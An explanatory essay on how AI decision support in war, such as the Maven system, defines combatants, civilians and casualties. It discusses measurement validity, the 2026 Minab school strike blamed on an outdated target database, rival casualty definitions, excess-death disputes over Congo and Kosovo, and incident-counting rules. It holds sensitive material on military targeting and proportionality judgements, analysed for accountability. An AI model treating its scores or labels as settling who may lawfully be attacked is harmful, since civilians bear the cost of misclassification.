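# How AI decision support in war should define combatants, civilians and casualties

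## Where definitions enter military decision support

Armed forces now use artificial intelligence (AI) to help choose targets, forecast how many civilians an attack will kill and count the dead. Before software can sort people into combatants, civilians and casualties, someone has to define those terms. In the law of war between states, a combatant is a member of the armed forces entitled to fight, other than medical and religious staff, and a civilian is roughly anyone outside the armed forces. A casualty is a person harmed by war, though some sources use the word only for the killed and others include the wounded, missing or captured. Many current wars involve armed groups with no uniforms and no public roll of members. In these wars, states, lawyers, statisticians and the warring parties disagree about all three terms. Their disagreements affect how many people an army thinks it may attack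 and how many civilians it reports having killed.

### What a decision support system is

A military decision support system is software that analyses data and gives assessments or recommendations to a human, who makes the decision. An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects targets and applies force to them without further human intervention. Diplomats and scholars have argued about autonomous weapons for years, and *AI in Military Decision Support Systems* (Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang, 2024) argues that this has drawn attention away from decision support systems, which may matter more. The paper also questions the word "support", because it presupposes that the software strengthens human judgement, when in many cases the software appears to weaken it.

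Decision support systems date from the 1970s, according to Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) in *Stop Saying "AI"*, and the early ones ran on decision trees that engineers wrote by hand. Such a system might compute an aircraft's range from its fuel and speed, and it gives the same answer every time. Anyone with access to the code can look up what it treats as a tank or a fighter. Newer systems learn from large sets of examples instead, so a system's working definition is spread across thousands of choices about which example belongs in which category, and nobody may ever have written it down in one place.

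The best-known current system is the Maven Smart System, which the data company Palantir builds for the Pentagon. Senior US officials said they relied on it in the 2026 war on Iran to identify priority targets and help choose weapons (Klare, 2026, *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*). *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, a guide from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, describes how it works. The platform combines drone video, satellite images, radar, intercepted signals and documents. At US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, it drew on 179 sources in 2024. Computer-vision models mark possible targets in the video with yellow boxes, and analysts check the markings. A user then selects a target, and the software ranks the aircraft or other weapons that could strike it, by time, distance and fuel. The user can order the strike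 and watch the result on the same screen.

In exercises in 2023 and 2024, about 20 soldiers using Maven matched the performance of a targeting cell that had more than 2,000 staff in the Iraq war. The researchers at CSIS believe the software can speed up decisions without making them less rigorous. Steven Feldstein, a former US deputy assistant secretary of state, thinks operators get far too little time to check that a target is legitimate (interviewed in O'Connor 2026, *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*). In either case, a hundredfold cut in staff leaves fewer people to notice when a category does not fit a particular case.

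Definitions matter for three of the jobs that such software does or could do:

- It helps to judge whom or what an army may attack. Under the rule of distinction, attackers may aim only at combatants, fighters and military objects, and never at civilians who are taking no direct part in the fighting. (A fighter is a member of an armed group whom the enemy may attack because of membership or role. Lawyers dispute the exact test.)
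- It forecasts civilian harm. Under the rule of proportionality, commanders must not launch an attack if they expect civilian harm that would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage.
- It can help to count the harm afterwards. Under the rule of precautions, attackers must do everything feasible to verify their targets and to keep civilian harm low, and an army that never counts has little idea whether its precautions work.

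Counting casualties gets the least attention. Larry Lewis, who advised the US State and Defense Departments on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk is that nobody checks the answer afterwards, and that this matters more than whether a human or a machine gave it. He added that militaries don't get civilian-protection features in their AI tools because they rarely ask for them.

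### From a concept to a piece of advice

*Measurement Validity* (2001), by the political scientists Robert Adcock and David Collier, provides a useful scheme for following a definition through a process like this. The article is about how scholars turn ideas such as democracy into data, and it distinguishes four levels. The top level is the background concept, everything people understand by a word, including conflicting senses. The second is the systematised concept, the one explicit definition a researcher adopts. The third is the indicators, the procedures for classifying or scoring cases. The bottom level is the scores those procedures give to particular cases.

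*Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) brought this way of thinking into machine learning. Jacobs and Wallach argue that developers confuse a construct, the idea they care about, with its operationalisation, the thing they record. One example is COMPAS, a program that scores defendants in American courts on their risk of reoffending. Its makers defined reoffending as a new arrest within two years. Because some crimes never lead to an arrest and some people are arrested for crimes they didn't commit, the program predicts arrests rather than reoffending. From here on, an operational definition means a rule that turns a concept into something a person or machine can record, such as "arrested again within two years". "Named on a membership list" is another, and armies and researchers have reason to use it because such lists exist and can be searched.

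A hypothetical case shows where the choices arise. Suppose 40 adults live in a compound. Ten of them fight for an armed group. Another six work for the group as cooks, drivers and clerks. All 16 are on the group's membership list. The other 24 have no connection to the group.

| Step | What people settle there | In the invented compound |
|---|---|---|
| Concept | What "fighter" means in all its usual senses | Someone who fights for the group, belongs to it or serves it |
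| Written rule | One explicit definition and a test for applying it | "Named on the group's membership list" |
| Label | Which category each training example gets | Analysts mark 5,000 old files "fighter" or "civilian" |
| Data features | Which traces of a person the system may use | Phone contacts, movements, addresses |
| Score | How the system turns those traces into a number | 0.83 for one of the cooks |
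| Cut-off | The score above which staff treat someone as a fighter | 0.80 |
| Total | Whom to add up, and under which heading | 16 fighters, 24 civilians |
| Advice | What to put in front of the commander | "Expect 12 civilian deaths" |

The last line assumes a weapon that kills half the people present, whoever they are. If the written rule instead defines a fighter as someone whose regular job is to fight, and nothing else changes, the same compound holds 10 fighters and 30 civilians, and the forecast rises from 12 civilian deaths to 15. A commander who may approve attacks with up to 14 expected civilian deaths would then have to refer this attack to a superior.

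Adcock and Collier's scheme ends with scores. Scholars can usually stop there, but an army acts on its results, so the table continues with cut-offs, totals and advice. Cut-offs need separate treatment because they determine what happens to people the system cannot classify with confidence.

A cook who works for an armed group phones the same people as its gunmen, sleeps at the same addresses and travels the same roads. If the rule is membership, these traces separate members from non-members quite well. If the rule is having a fighting job, the system must tell cooks from gunmen on nearly identical evidence, and it will make many more mistakes. A development team that compares the two rules by accuracy will therefore tend to prefer membership because it suits the data, even though it may be the wrong rule in law.

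### Validity and reliability

Validity and reliability are standard tests for any measurement. A measure is valid to the extent that its scores capture the intended concept, and reliable to the extent that it gives the same case the same score when someone measures again. *Neither Valid nor Reliable* (2025), a paper on using language models as judges, restates Jacobs and Wallach's account of these terms, in which validity has seven aspects. One is content validity, the extent to which a measure covers everything relevant in the concept. Another is convergent validity, the extent to which it agrees with other measures of the same thing. An analyst could test the convergent validity of a list of an armed group's members by comparing it with prisoners' statements or the group's own funeral notices.

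Jacobs and Wallach use height to show what repetition can and cannot cure. Each measurement equals the true height plus an error:

ĥₙ = h + εₙ

Here h is the person's true height, ĥₙ is the nth measurement and εₙ is its error. With a fair ruler, the errors fall on both sides of zero, and the average of many measurements approaches h. On dating websites, both men and women overstate their height, men by more, so collecting more profiles only makes the wrong average more precise. Military data can be biased in the same way. If analysts promptly record that a building has become a barracks but seldom record that one has stopped being a barracks, the errors will be buildings wrongly listed as military, and consulting the record again will not correct them.

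A system's own confidence does not help either. In 2021 an experimental US Air Force targeting system was right about 25 per cent of the time in real conditions while rating its confidence at 90 per cent. Daniel Simpson, then a major general responsible for Air Force intelligence, blamed the wrong training data, according to Air Force Times. Image recognition has improved a great deal since, but better models do not remove the cause. The score reflects how closely a new case resembles the labelled examples, not whether people labelled those examples correctly or by a sensible rule.

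### Facts, borderline cases and rules

When two analysts give the same person different labels, they may be disagreeing about quite different things.

Two people may disagree about facts that a sharper image would settle, such as whether a man in a video is carrying a rocket launcher or a length of pipe.

Two people may agree on the facts and the rule and still disagree about a borderline case. Suppose both accept that a fighter is someone whose regular job is to fight, and both know that a man drove ammunition to the front twice last month. They may still disagree about whether two trips count as regular. Worked examples and a supervisor's ruling would settle the question, though more film of him driving would not, and they could then apply the ruling to the next driver.

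Two people may also disagree about which rule is right. One counts everyone on an armed group's membership list as a fighter, while the other counts cooks and clerks as civilians even if they are on the list. They can agree on every fact about a cook, and each can apply the other's rule correctly, but they will still label him differently.

Adcock and Collier ask scholars to separate measurement problems from disputes about concepts. Jacobs and Wallach apply the same distinction to software. They argue that disputes about how to understand a concept are disputes about values, and that people should conduct them openly as such. When these disputes are presented as mathematics, the people the system will affect most find them hard to follow. Jacobs and Wallach also argue that values play a part in measurement, which seems right for war. For example, deciding that two trips make a regular job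 partly means deciding how much risk to put on drivers.

A training set does not record why analysts disagreed about a label. If six analysts out of ten label a man "fighter", the data contain the same six-to-four split whether the other four saw a blurrier image or held a different view of the law. Developers who use the majority label treat both kinds of disagreement as noise.

### The strike on the school at Minab

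A missile strike in 2026 illustrates a plain error of fact, which is very different from a dispute over definitions. On 28 February, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, the strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh Elementary School in the southern city of Minab. American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the war's first 24 hours with Maven's help. O'Connor puts the school's death toll at 156 civilians, including 120 children. Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 adults died, according to Egypt Independent.

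The totals differ, but nobody disputes that the children were civilians. The school belonged to a network for families with close ties to the Revolutionary Guard, Iran's paramilitary force, and stood inside the same walled compound as a Guard base. Shiva Amelirad, a representative of an international union who once taught in Iran, told the Associated Press in a story carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that children are civilians whatever their family background. Experts cited by The Washington Post, in a report the Inquirer also ran, said the school's location did not make it a lawful target. In March, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth alleged that attacks were coming from schools in Iran, a claim about the use of buildings that evidence could confirm or refute.

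The error was in the American target database, which still labelled the building a military site because it had once been part of the Guard base. An analyst noticed the change in 2019 and recorded it in a digital tool, but that tool was not linked to the database the military uses to develop targets. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* gives this account, citing the Los Angeles Times. Staff reviewed the building several times afterwards without correcting the entry, so the label was reliable in the sense used above, though not valid.

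The school had a website and years of online presence, as a Reuters investigation in The Business Standard, *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence*, showed. The New York Times reported that the military had used seven-year-old images, which would date them to about 2019. Satellite pictures already showed the school's separate entrance by early 2016 and a play area by 2017, so the age of the images cannot be the whole explanation. Someone also had to check them for signs of civilian use. Three sources told CNN that the target-development platform had displayed repeated warnings to re-check old intelligence and that officials had ignored them for "expediency", according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026).

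How much the software is to blame is still unsettled. According to media accounts summarised in heise online's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran*, Maven adopted the wrong classification and passed it on without verification. Albergotti (2026) reports in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* that former officials and people familiar with the campaign said humans were at fault. In *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (2026), the law professor Rebecca Crootof holds the Pentagon responsible and compares Minab with two American strikes in Afghanistan, one on a medical facility in 2015 and one on misidentified people in 2021.

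The official inquiry has not resolved the matter in public. Investigators gave their findings to Central Command in April, and members of Congress demanded their release in July (Stewart and Ali, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*, 2026). Press accounts of the unreleased review appeared in September. According to International Business Times UK's *Pentagon Blames AI System for Deadly US Strike* (2026), the reviewers pointed to outdated intelligence, cuts in the staff who work on civilian harm, and reliance on Palantir's system. Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026) also lists stale satellite images among the causes. The Pentagon had published nothing by 26 November. Even a full release might not show how much the software contributed. Asked about another strike, a US military spokesperson said the military had "no way of knowing"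 whether it had used AI in specific attacks (Airwars, *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?*, 2026).

The military could address the failures at Minab by connecting its databases, acting on the warnings and comparing each target with a public map, a check that some targeting experts want to automate. These steps all supply missing facts, so they would not help with the cook in the hypothetical compound, whose file is already complete.

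### Is "civilian" an essentially contested concept?

In 1956 the philosopher W. B. Gallie coined the term "essentially contested" for concepts that people keep disputing without anyone being confused or dishonest. His examples included art and democracy. According to Gallie, such a concept expresses approval of whatever it describes. It has several parts, which people rank differently, and all sides trace their use of it to a shared model. Jacobs and Wallach consider fairness an essentially contested concept.

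"Civilian" partly fits Gallie's description of an essentially contested concept. The word carries a judgement, since calling someone a civilian says that attacking them would be wrong. It also combines several criteria: civilians do not belong to a fighting force, threaten nobody and stay out of the military effort. But Gallie's concepts are open to dispute in every case, whereas many people are clearly civilians. The children at Minab, for example, met every criterion. "Civilian" is also a legal term, which states wrote into treaties so that soldiers could apply it under pressure. States could narrow the dispute over its meaning by agreeing on a further rule, which would not work for a concept like art.

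So Gallie's label is too strong for the word as a whole. "Civilian" is better described as a contested category, meaning that informed people disagree about its boundary and more data would not settle the disagreement. They disagree when the strands of the definition conflict. The cook belongs to the group and feeds people who pose a threat, but he poses none himself. Someone who gives most weight to membership will call him a fighter, while someone who gives most weight to threat will call him a civilian.

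## What counts as a casualty

Most institutions that count casualties have a written definition of "casualty", but the definitions differ, and other people repeat the figures without them. Lacina and Gleditsch (2005), in *Monitoring Trends in Global Combat*, complained that scholars and the media often compare numbers that measure different things. They distinguished combatant deaths, battle deaths and war deaths, which are easy to confuse.

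### Rival definitions

For an army, a casualty is someone it can no longer use, at least for a while. A 1973 US Marine Corps definition in the *Love/Dupuy Collection* covers "any person lost to his organization", whether dead, wounded, sick, captured, interned or missing. The US Department of Defense's current rule, *DoDI 1300.18* (2008), lists six statuses: deceased, whereabouts unknown, missing, and three grades of illness or injury, the lowest being "not seriously injured". A soldier with malaria can therefore be a casualty. The rule covers the department's own people, not enemy dead or foreign bystanders.

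In everyday speech and many news reports, "casualties" means the dead, but military casualty figures also include the wounded and missing. Readers often confuse the two when they see figures for Russian losses in Ukraine. In January 2026 the Center for Strategic and International Studies put Russian casualties at nearly 1.2 million killed, wounded and missing, including up to 325,000 dead. Reading the total as deaths overstates them almost fourfold. The total also doesn't show how many soldiers Russia has permanently lost, since some of the wounded return to their units and may be wounded again.

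The UN human rights office (OHCHR) has no single definition of a casualty. In its *Guidance on Casualty Recording* (2019), the office asks each team to decide whether to include injuries and fighters, and then to keep the definition stable so that figures stay comparable over time. In wars, its teams have generally recorded deaths and injuries that weapons cause directly, mostly among civilians. The UN mission in Libya even excluded people executed by their captors from its civilian casualty figures, because those deaths did not result directly from the fighting.

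Every Casualty Worldwide (2016), an organisation that sets standards for recording war deaths, limits casualty recording to "direct violent deaths from armed violence". This excludes the wounded. It includes fighters as well as civilians, since the organisation's co-founders, Dardagan and Sloboda (2016), want a record of every individual who dies in armed violence.

Many scholars use the Uppsala Conflict Data Program's (UCDP) category of "battle-related deaths". The *UCDP Battle-related Deaths Dataset Codebook* (Pettersson, 2026) defines these as deaths caused by the warring parties and directly related to combat. The total includes both soldiers and civilians, such as children killed when a missile meant for a military base hits their school. It excludes villagers whom gunmen line up and shoot, because UCDP counts deaths from attacks aimed only at civilians separately, as "one-sided violence".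 Its much broader term, "war-related deaths", includes those villagers as well as deaths from disease, hunger and crime.

### Four hard cases

**A suicide after combat**

Whether a casualty is recorded as an injury or a death depends partly on how long deaths are counted. The Pentagon sets no time limit for deaths from wounds received in a combat zone, but sets a limit of 120 days for deaths from illness and other physical injuries. It excludes self-inflicted wounds and combat fatigue from "hostile" casualties, so a soldier who kills himself on base after a hard tour is a non-hostile casualty. If he kills himself years after leaving the army, he probably won't appear in any military count, because the Pentagon's casualty database covers deaths on active duty. Uppsala and Every Casualty Worldwide would exclude him in both cases.

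Suppose an attack on a power station shuts down a dialysis clinic and a patient dies within the week. Such chains of events are common. *Speed, Scale and Disregard* (McAvoy, Rogers and Gillard, 2026), a review of six conflicts for the Norwegian Refugee Council, identifies energy systems as central to the damage because healthcare and water treatment fail without power. Every Casualty's *Direct and indirect conflict deaths* gives the similar example of a sick person who dies because fighting prevents them from reaching a hospital, and classes that death as indirect.

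OHCHR also treats deaths from lost access to essential services as indirect, but it counts some deaths caused by means other than weapons, such as starvation tactics, as direct. The notes to the UN's indicator of conflict deaths, published by the Palestinian statistics office (PCBS, 2024), go further and list an ambulance stopped at a checkpoint as an example of direct killing. So a patient's death after a power cut would seem to be direct if the attackers cut the power to deny treatment, but indirect if they wanted to stop a munitions factory. The medical facts are the same in both cases, and the person filling in the record may never learn what the attackers intended.

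In practice, the patient's death will usually go unrecorded because OHCHR's teams verify deaths one at a time and rarely have enough information to do that for indirect deaths. The UN target that OHCHR monitors nevertheless covers both direct and indirect deaths, according to Every Casualty's *SDG indicator 16.1.2 and OHCHR Guidance on Casualty Recording*.

Neighbours saw a man enter a building an hour before a bomb destroyed it, and nobody has found his body in the rubble. Under the Pentagon's rule, a commander would list a soldier in the same position as "whereabouts unknown", normally reach a preliminary view within ten days, and could declare him dead without any remains. A civilian recorder has no power to declare a death. OHCHR generally wants two further independent sources to confirm a report, or one if the original witness is reliable, so the man's death may enter the record months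 late. Household surveys such as the Gaza Mortality Survey, which ask families directly, may pick it up sooner. Until such deaths are confirmed, a count of "confirmed dead" will be too low by an amount that depends on how many buildings have collapsed and how fast crews can dig.

Suppose an armed group fires a rocket at the enemy, but it falls short and kills a woman in the group's own town. Uppsala would count her, since a warring party caused her death in combat. OHCHR would too, and would record the alleged perpetrator in a separate field. The Pentagon likewise includes its own troops hit by friendly fire among hostile casualties. Using such a total as a count of people the enemy killed causes errors. An army checking its forecasts of civilian deaths must first exclude this woman, or it will correct its software for a death it did not cause.

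### Excess deaths

Researchers can avoid classifying individual deaths altogether by comparing the total with what they would have expected in peacetime:

excess deaths = observed deaths − expected deaths

When they have death rates from a survey, this becomes

E = (m − b) × P × t

where m is the death rate during the war, b is the baseline rate without it, P is the population and t is the length of the period. The dialysis patient and the suicidal veteran both count, provided they would otherwise have outlived the period. The man under the rubble counts as soon as his family reports him dead. The method has its own gaps. It gives no names, and a war that keeps people off the roads will have some of its victims cancelled out by drivers who did not crash.

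A bigger difficulty is that nobody can observe b, because it describes the country as it would have been without the war. Small changes in b also change the answer a lot.

### The dispute over Congo

The best-known example is the Democratic Republic of Congo, where the International Rescue Committee (IRC), an aid organisation, sponsored five mortality surveys between 2000 and 2007. Coghlan, Ngoy and colleagues reported the last survey in *Mortality in the Democratic Republic of Congo* and estimated a total of 5.4 million excess deaths between August 1998 and April 2007. Of these, 2.1 million came after the war formally ended in 2002.

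For the last survey, interviewers visited 14,000 households and found 2.2 deaths per 1,000 people per month. Coghlan and colleagues took as their baseline the average for sub-Saharan Africa, 1.4, and used a population of 59.9 million and a period of 16 months. With these rounded figures, the formula gives about 767,000 excess deaths. They worked region by region and got 727,000, with a plausible range from 522,000 to 1.05 million. Putting other baselines into the same sum changes the result as follows:

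| Baseline, deaths per 1,000 per month | Origin | Excess deaths, January 2006 to April 2007 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | UNICEF's estimate for Congo before the war | 958,000 |
| 1.4 | Sub-Saharan average | 767,000 |
| 2.0 | Rate preferred by the IRC's critics | 192,000 |

Raising the baseline from 1.4 to 2.0 removes three-quarters of the deaths, although not one interview has changed.

The critics were the Human Security Report Project, a research group at Simon Fraser University in Canada. Its director, Andrew Mack, told VOA (2010) that the IRC had not carried out its first two surveys scientifically and that the later work used far too low a pre-war death rate. African Arguments' *Human Security Report* (2010) summarised the group's reply to its opponents, which said the samples in those early surveys were unrepresentative. African Arguments' *Are Wars Becoming Less Lethal?* (2010) reported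 that the group thought the total was about three times too high, which would reduce it to roughly 1.8 million.

Congo Research Group (2010) sided with the IRC on the baseline death rate. It pointed out that the IRC had considered a rate of 1.3 from the 1984 census and UNICEF's 1.2 for 1996, but chose the higher sub-Saharan figure of 1.5 to avoid exaggerating the war's toll. Kapend, Bijak and Hinde (2020), in *The Democratic Republic of the Congo armed conflict 1998-2004*, put the 1984 census rate at close to 1.6, not 1.3. They added that the country grew poorer and worse governed after the mid-1980s, so the rate was more likely to have risen than fallen.

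Kapend and colleagues made their own estimate by using the census and three later household surveys to project the population with and without the war. They got a range of 1 million to 1.9 million and advised others to publish ranges too. They also cite a study by Lambert and Lohlé-Tart that estimated only 0.2 million.

Some of the criticism of the IRC seems unfair. Kapend and colleagues accuse it of applying results from the war zones to the whole country, yet Coghlan and colleagues assign the 3.3 million wartime deaths to the insecure east alone. That figure could still be wrong, because the early surveys may have misrepresented the east. The true figure is probably well below 5.4 million, but the evidence is too thin to say how far below.

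Better records would settle part of this, such as the death rate in 1997, but not what to compare Congo with. The stated aim of the last IRC survey was to estimate deaths above the sub-Saharan average. After decades of misrule, Congo might have been much deadlier than that average even at peace, and the excess over the average includes people who died of bad government. An estimate measured against Congo's own likely path without the war would leave out most of those people. Both figures are worth knowing, but only the estimate based on Congo's likely path is a toll of the war.

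### Kosovo

In Kosovo the choice between direct and indirect deaths hardly matters. The Kosovo Memory Book is a register of named victims from 1998 to 2000, built by the Humanitarian Law Center in Belgrade and its sister organisation in Kosovo. Krüger and Ball (2014), in *Evaluation of the Database of the Kosovo Memory Book*, compared it with ten other databases and judged it very close to complete. Of its 13,517 war victims, 11,532 had been killed and 1,704 had disappeared. The other 281, or 2.1 per cent, were civilians who died from such things as food shortages, lack of medicine or hardship while in hiding. (The register has since grown to 13,625 names, according to the Humanitarian Law Center's *Kosovo Memory Book*.)

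In Congo, violence caused less than 10 per cent of deaths in the first four surveys and 0.4 per cent in the last. A tally of violent deaths would include nearly everyone in the Kosovo register but omit most of Congo's excess deaths.

The two sets of figures are not strictly comparable. Congo's percentages are shares of all deaths, including those that would have happened in peacetime, while Kosovo's 281 are people whose deaths researchers individually traced to the war. Some families probably didn't think to report an old man who died for lack of medicine, and other organisations' lists would be a poor way to find such missing deaths. But the gap is far too wide for these problems to explain. Killing in Kosovo was concentrated in a few months of 1999, while Congo's health services and food supply broke down over years.

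Even a careful register can leave it unclear whether a death was direct or indirect. In July 2026 a Kosovo government institute published the country's first official list of wartime victims, with 13,227 people, of whom 241 "died as a consequence" of the war. Prishtina Insight's *Kosovo Unveils First Official Figures of Wartime Victims* (2026) attributes these 241 deaths to injuries, but also reports that 94 children died from wartime conditions. Anyone who merges the list with another database would need to find out whether the institute meant deaths from injuries, which are direct, or deaths from wartime conditions, which are usually indirect.

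### Should purpose choose the definition?

Each definition makes sense for the people who use it. A commander planning tomorrow's attack needs to know how many soldiers are available, so a captured soldier counts as a loss just as a dead one does. The Kosovo Memory Book was meant above all to restore the victims' dignity by naming them, so it includes both soldiers and civilians, and it covers deaths after the war because revenge killings continued. A prosecutor needs to link a death to somebody's act, and OHCHR warns that an entry in a casualty record does not by itself mean that anyone broke the law. A health ministry deciding where to send vaccines and generators needs to know the number of excess deaths.

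Purpose is a good guide to which definitions to reject, but a weaker guide to which one to adopt. The IRC and its critics both used excess deaths to measure the human cost of the same war, yet their estimates differed by millions. Two lawyers who both want to establish responsibility can disagree about whether to count the dialysis patient. An institution can also choose a purpose that makes it look better. For example, an army that counts casualties only to improve its aim has no reason to look for patients who died when the power failed.

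People also reuse casualty figures for purposes other than the original one. OHCHR lists early warning, reparations, court cases and changes in military tactics among the uses of casualty records. It therefore seems wiser to record the components separately (how a person died, when, whether anyone found the body, whose weapon it was) and let each user add up the ones they need. The Kosovo database also keeps what each source reported apart from the researchers' own judgement, so a later reader can reclassify a death without starting again. Readers cannot do this if the software stores only "12 casualties".

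## Counting incident by incident

Researchers build an incident-based tally by recording individual events or victims from news reports, hospitals, witnesses or official lists. Anyone who doubts the count can look up a particular strike, see who is listed as killed and dispute the entry. An army needs this kind of record to compare its forecasts of civilian harm with what happened, because a national total cannot show which attack went wrong.

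### How researchers build a tally

Iraq Body Count, for example, is a volunteer project that records violent civilian deaths in Iraq since the 2003 invasion. Its researchers collect press reports, NGO reports, and hospital, morgue and other official figures. They extract up to 18 details, including each incident's place and weapon and each victim's name, age and occupation. The project requires at least two independent sources for every death, except in a few entries marked "provisional". At least two more volunteers check each entry before publication.

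Sources often disagree, so Iraq Body Count records a range. Its maximum is the highest figure that at least two independent sources published, and its minimum is the lowest figure that two published. If two outlets report 9 civilian deaths in a bombing, two report 12 and one reports 15, the entry reads 9 to 12. The 15 is excluded because only one outlet reported it. If the first two outlets had written "at least 9", the project would not treat that as conflicting with 12. The minimum falls to zero if two sources state that nobody died, but not if they were merely unable to confirm any deaths.

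The researchers must also avoid counting the same death twice. Say a bombing killed 12 people, and the city morgue reports 30 bodies for that week. If the 12 are clearly among the 30, the total is 30. If they might be, the project subtracts them only from the minimum, which gives a range of 30 to 42. Similarly, it adds deaths of people whose civilian status is in doubt only to the maximum. A published range can therefore combine uncertainty about how many people died with uncertainty about whether they were civilians, and a reader who sees only the two totals can't tell how much of the range comes from each.

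When witnesses disagree, Iraq Body Count asks who was best placed to know. Medics usually see more of the victims than a bystander does, and a bystander may mistake unconscious people for dead ones. But the bystander may know better whether the bomb was in a parked car or a moving one.

Names make duplicates much easier to find. OHCHR asks its teams to make every effort to collect them but recommends counting unidentified victims too, because in some places the unidentified may be mostly women and children. A stricter count for Syria accepted only killings with a date, a place and the victim's first name, family name and father's name.

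### Five sets of rules

Four other recorders make different choices. Airwars' *Methodology* describes how the British monitoring group searches local-language news and social media for claims of civilian harm, then grades each claim. OHCHR's preferred standard of proof is "reasonable grounds to believe" that the deaths occurred in connection with the conflict. ACLED, which logs political violence and demonstrations worldwide, explains its rules in *Fatalities* (2023). The last is the Uppsala programme, whose category of battle-related deaths appeared in the previous section.

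| Recorder | Whom it counts | Evidence it asks for | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq Body Count | Civilians killed violently in Iraq, including local police | Two independent sources | Most combatants, foreign security contractors, non-violent deaths |
| Airwars | Civilians harmed by foreign military action, mainly air and artillery strikes | Any public claim, which it then grades | Harm that nobody reported publicly |
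| OHCHR | In wars, usually civilians killed or injured by weapons | Several independent sources | Most indirect deaths |
| ACLED | Anyone killed in a reported violent event | A source report, which it does not verify independently | Injuries, indirect deaths, which side suffered the losses |
| Uppsala (battle-related deaths) | Soldiers and civilians killed in combat | Some form of verification | Conflicts with fewer than 25 such deaths a year, attacks aimed only at civilians |

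For the bombing with five conflicting reports, ACLED would record 9, because it uses the most conservative figure. Uppsala publishes low, best and high estimates. According to Pettersson, its best estimate follows the most reliable source, or the lower figure if the researchers can't tell which source is most reliable. The high estimate could reach 15 if the researchers found the fifth outlet's report plausible.

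ACLED also has conventions for vague reports. It records "dozens" as 12 deaths and "hundreds" as 100. If a report mentions deaths but gives no number, ACLED enters 3, or 10 when the circumstances suggest a high toll. If a report mentions only "casualties", ACLED assumes that everyone was injured and enters zero deaths. These rules keep the data consistent, but anyone who trains or tests software on the data should know that many of the 3s come from this convention rather than from a count.

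ACLED's totals for "civilian fatalities" are even more misleading. They include only civilians killed in attacks aimed at civilians. When a strike on an armed group also kills civilians, ACLED records those deaths only in the event's overall toll. Commanders have to forecast these deaths under the rule of proportionality. A developer who used the civilian column to test such forecasts would find almost none of them.

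The word "civilian" can also have a broader meaning in these counts than in law. Iraq Body Count excludes fighters only if they are 18 or over, so it counts a 16-year-old militia gunman. It also counts a soldier whose captors execute him. The project says that the boundary raises legal and moral questions that nobody has fully resolved.

### Why tallies undercount, and when they overcount

Small incidents are the easiest to miss, and a demand for two sources makes this worse. Suppose three outlets cover a region and each independently reports a given incident with probability p. The chance that at least two of them report it is

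3p²(1 − p) + p³

If p is 0.9 for an incident with 40 deaths and 0.2 for an incident with 2 deaths, the chances that at least two sources record them are about 97 per cent and 10 per cent. In a war with 5 of the large incidents and 100 of the small ones, each kind kills 200 people. On average, a two-source tally would include about 215 of the 400 deaths, 90 per cent of them from the large incidents. Accepting a single source would raise the total to about 297. An army that tested its forecasts against the two-source tally would conclude that small strikes kill almost no one.

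News coverage of wars is uneven. ACLED notes that international media may ignore events below a certain death toll, and that new media such as Telegram channels report more from cities. It says adding sources does not necessarily help, because sources with the same bias amplify it, so it puts more effort into finding local partners. Its counts can still fall far short. ACLED's guide to its Sudan data cites a London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine estimate of more than 26,000 violent deaths in Khartoum state during the war's first 14 months. ACLED had recorded fewer than that for the whole country.

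Iraq Body Count does not claim to be complete either. According to the British Iraq Inquiry's *Civilian casualties*, the project calls its count an "irrefutable baseline". In April 2016 the count stood at between 156,531 and 175,101 violent civilian deaths. Hicks and colleagues analysed 92,614 deaths from the project's first five years and found that the perpetrator was unknown in 74 per cent of them, so the foreign armies in Iraq could not have used those entries to learn from their own mistakes.

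The people who supply the figures have their own interests. A warring party may exaggerate enemy losses to look strong, or play down civilian deaths to avoid criticism. The Iraq Inquiry found that the British government paid attention to civilian deaths because it wanted to rebut accusations and maintain support for the war. Officials spent more time on which department should handle the issue than on finding out how many civilians had died.

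Monitors can also overcount by making double entries, believing false claims or recording dead fighters as civilians. When a suicide bomber attacks civilians, ACLED's civilian total includes the bomber. A monitor may also attribute a real death to the wrong party. Airwars has treated Somali government references to "international partners" as signs of an American role, but New America's *An Alleged Turkish Strike in Somalia Emphasizes the Challenge of Tracking Strikes* warns that several foreign forces now operate in Somalia. The article, as reposted by Hiiraan Online, concludes that this inference almost certainly assigns too many operations to the United States. Airwars' director, Emily Tripp, defends the approach as necessary. In August 2024 the group added a category for unknown international forces.

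In most wars, undercounting is probably a larger error than double counting. Recorders explicitly check for duplicates, but they can't detect an incident that nobody reported.

### How the standard of proof changes the total

Airwars' grades show how much a count of civilian casualties depends on the standard of proof. "Confirmed" means that an armed force has accepted responsibility. "Fair" means that two or more credible sources reported the harm and that a force was confirmed, or likely, to have acted nearby. "Weak" claims have a single source, and "contested" claims have more than one party that may be responsible. Airwars marks a claim "discounted" if the evidence shows that the dead were combatants, that someone else was responsible or that no civilian was harmed.

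In early 2020 Airwars published its first estimates of civilian deaths from American operations in Somalia, covering 2007 onward. US Africa Command (AFRICOM), the command responsible for those operations, had admitted 2 deaths. Airwars put the likely toll at 71 to 139, and local sources had alleged 284. Only 31 of the 61 alleged incidents met the middle standard, according to The Intercept (2020). Depending on which of the three standards a commander chose, they could call the campaign almost harmless or very harmful without disputing any of the reports.

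A strict standard treats every unproven death as if it had not happened, even though it can look like the cautious choice. A 2018 strike near the Somali town of El Buur shows how wrong that can be. AFRICOM first announced that the strike had killed five "terrorists" (The Intercept, 2019). A Pentagon investigation, which The Intercept (2023) later published, acknowledged that it had killed a woman and a child. The Americans had mistaken the two for an adult man, and the investigators never established how many people died.

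Standards also vary between wars. In Gaza, where local sources seldom name the attacker, Airwars grades a credible incident as "fair" if a single source does. This is sensible, since demanding more would exclude much of the harm, but a "fair" grade therefore does not require quite the same evidence in Gaza as in Somalia.

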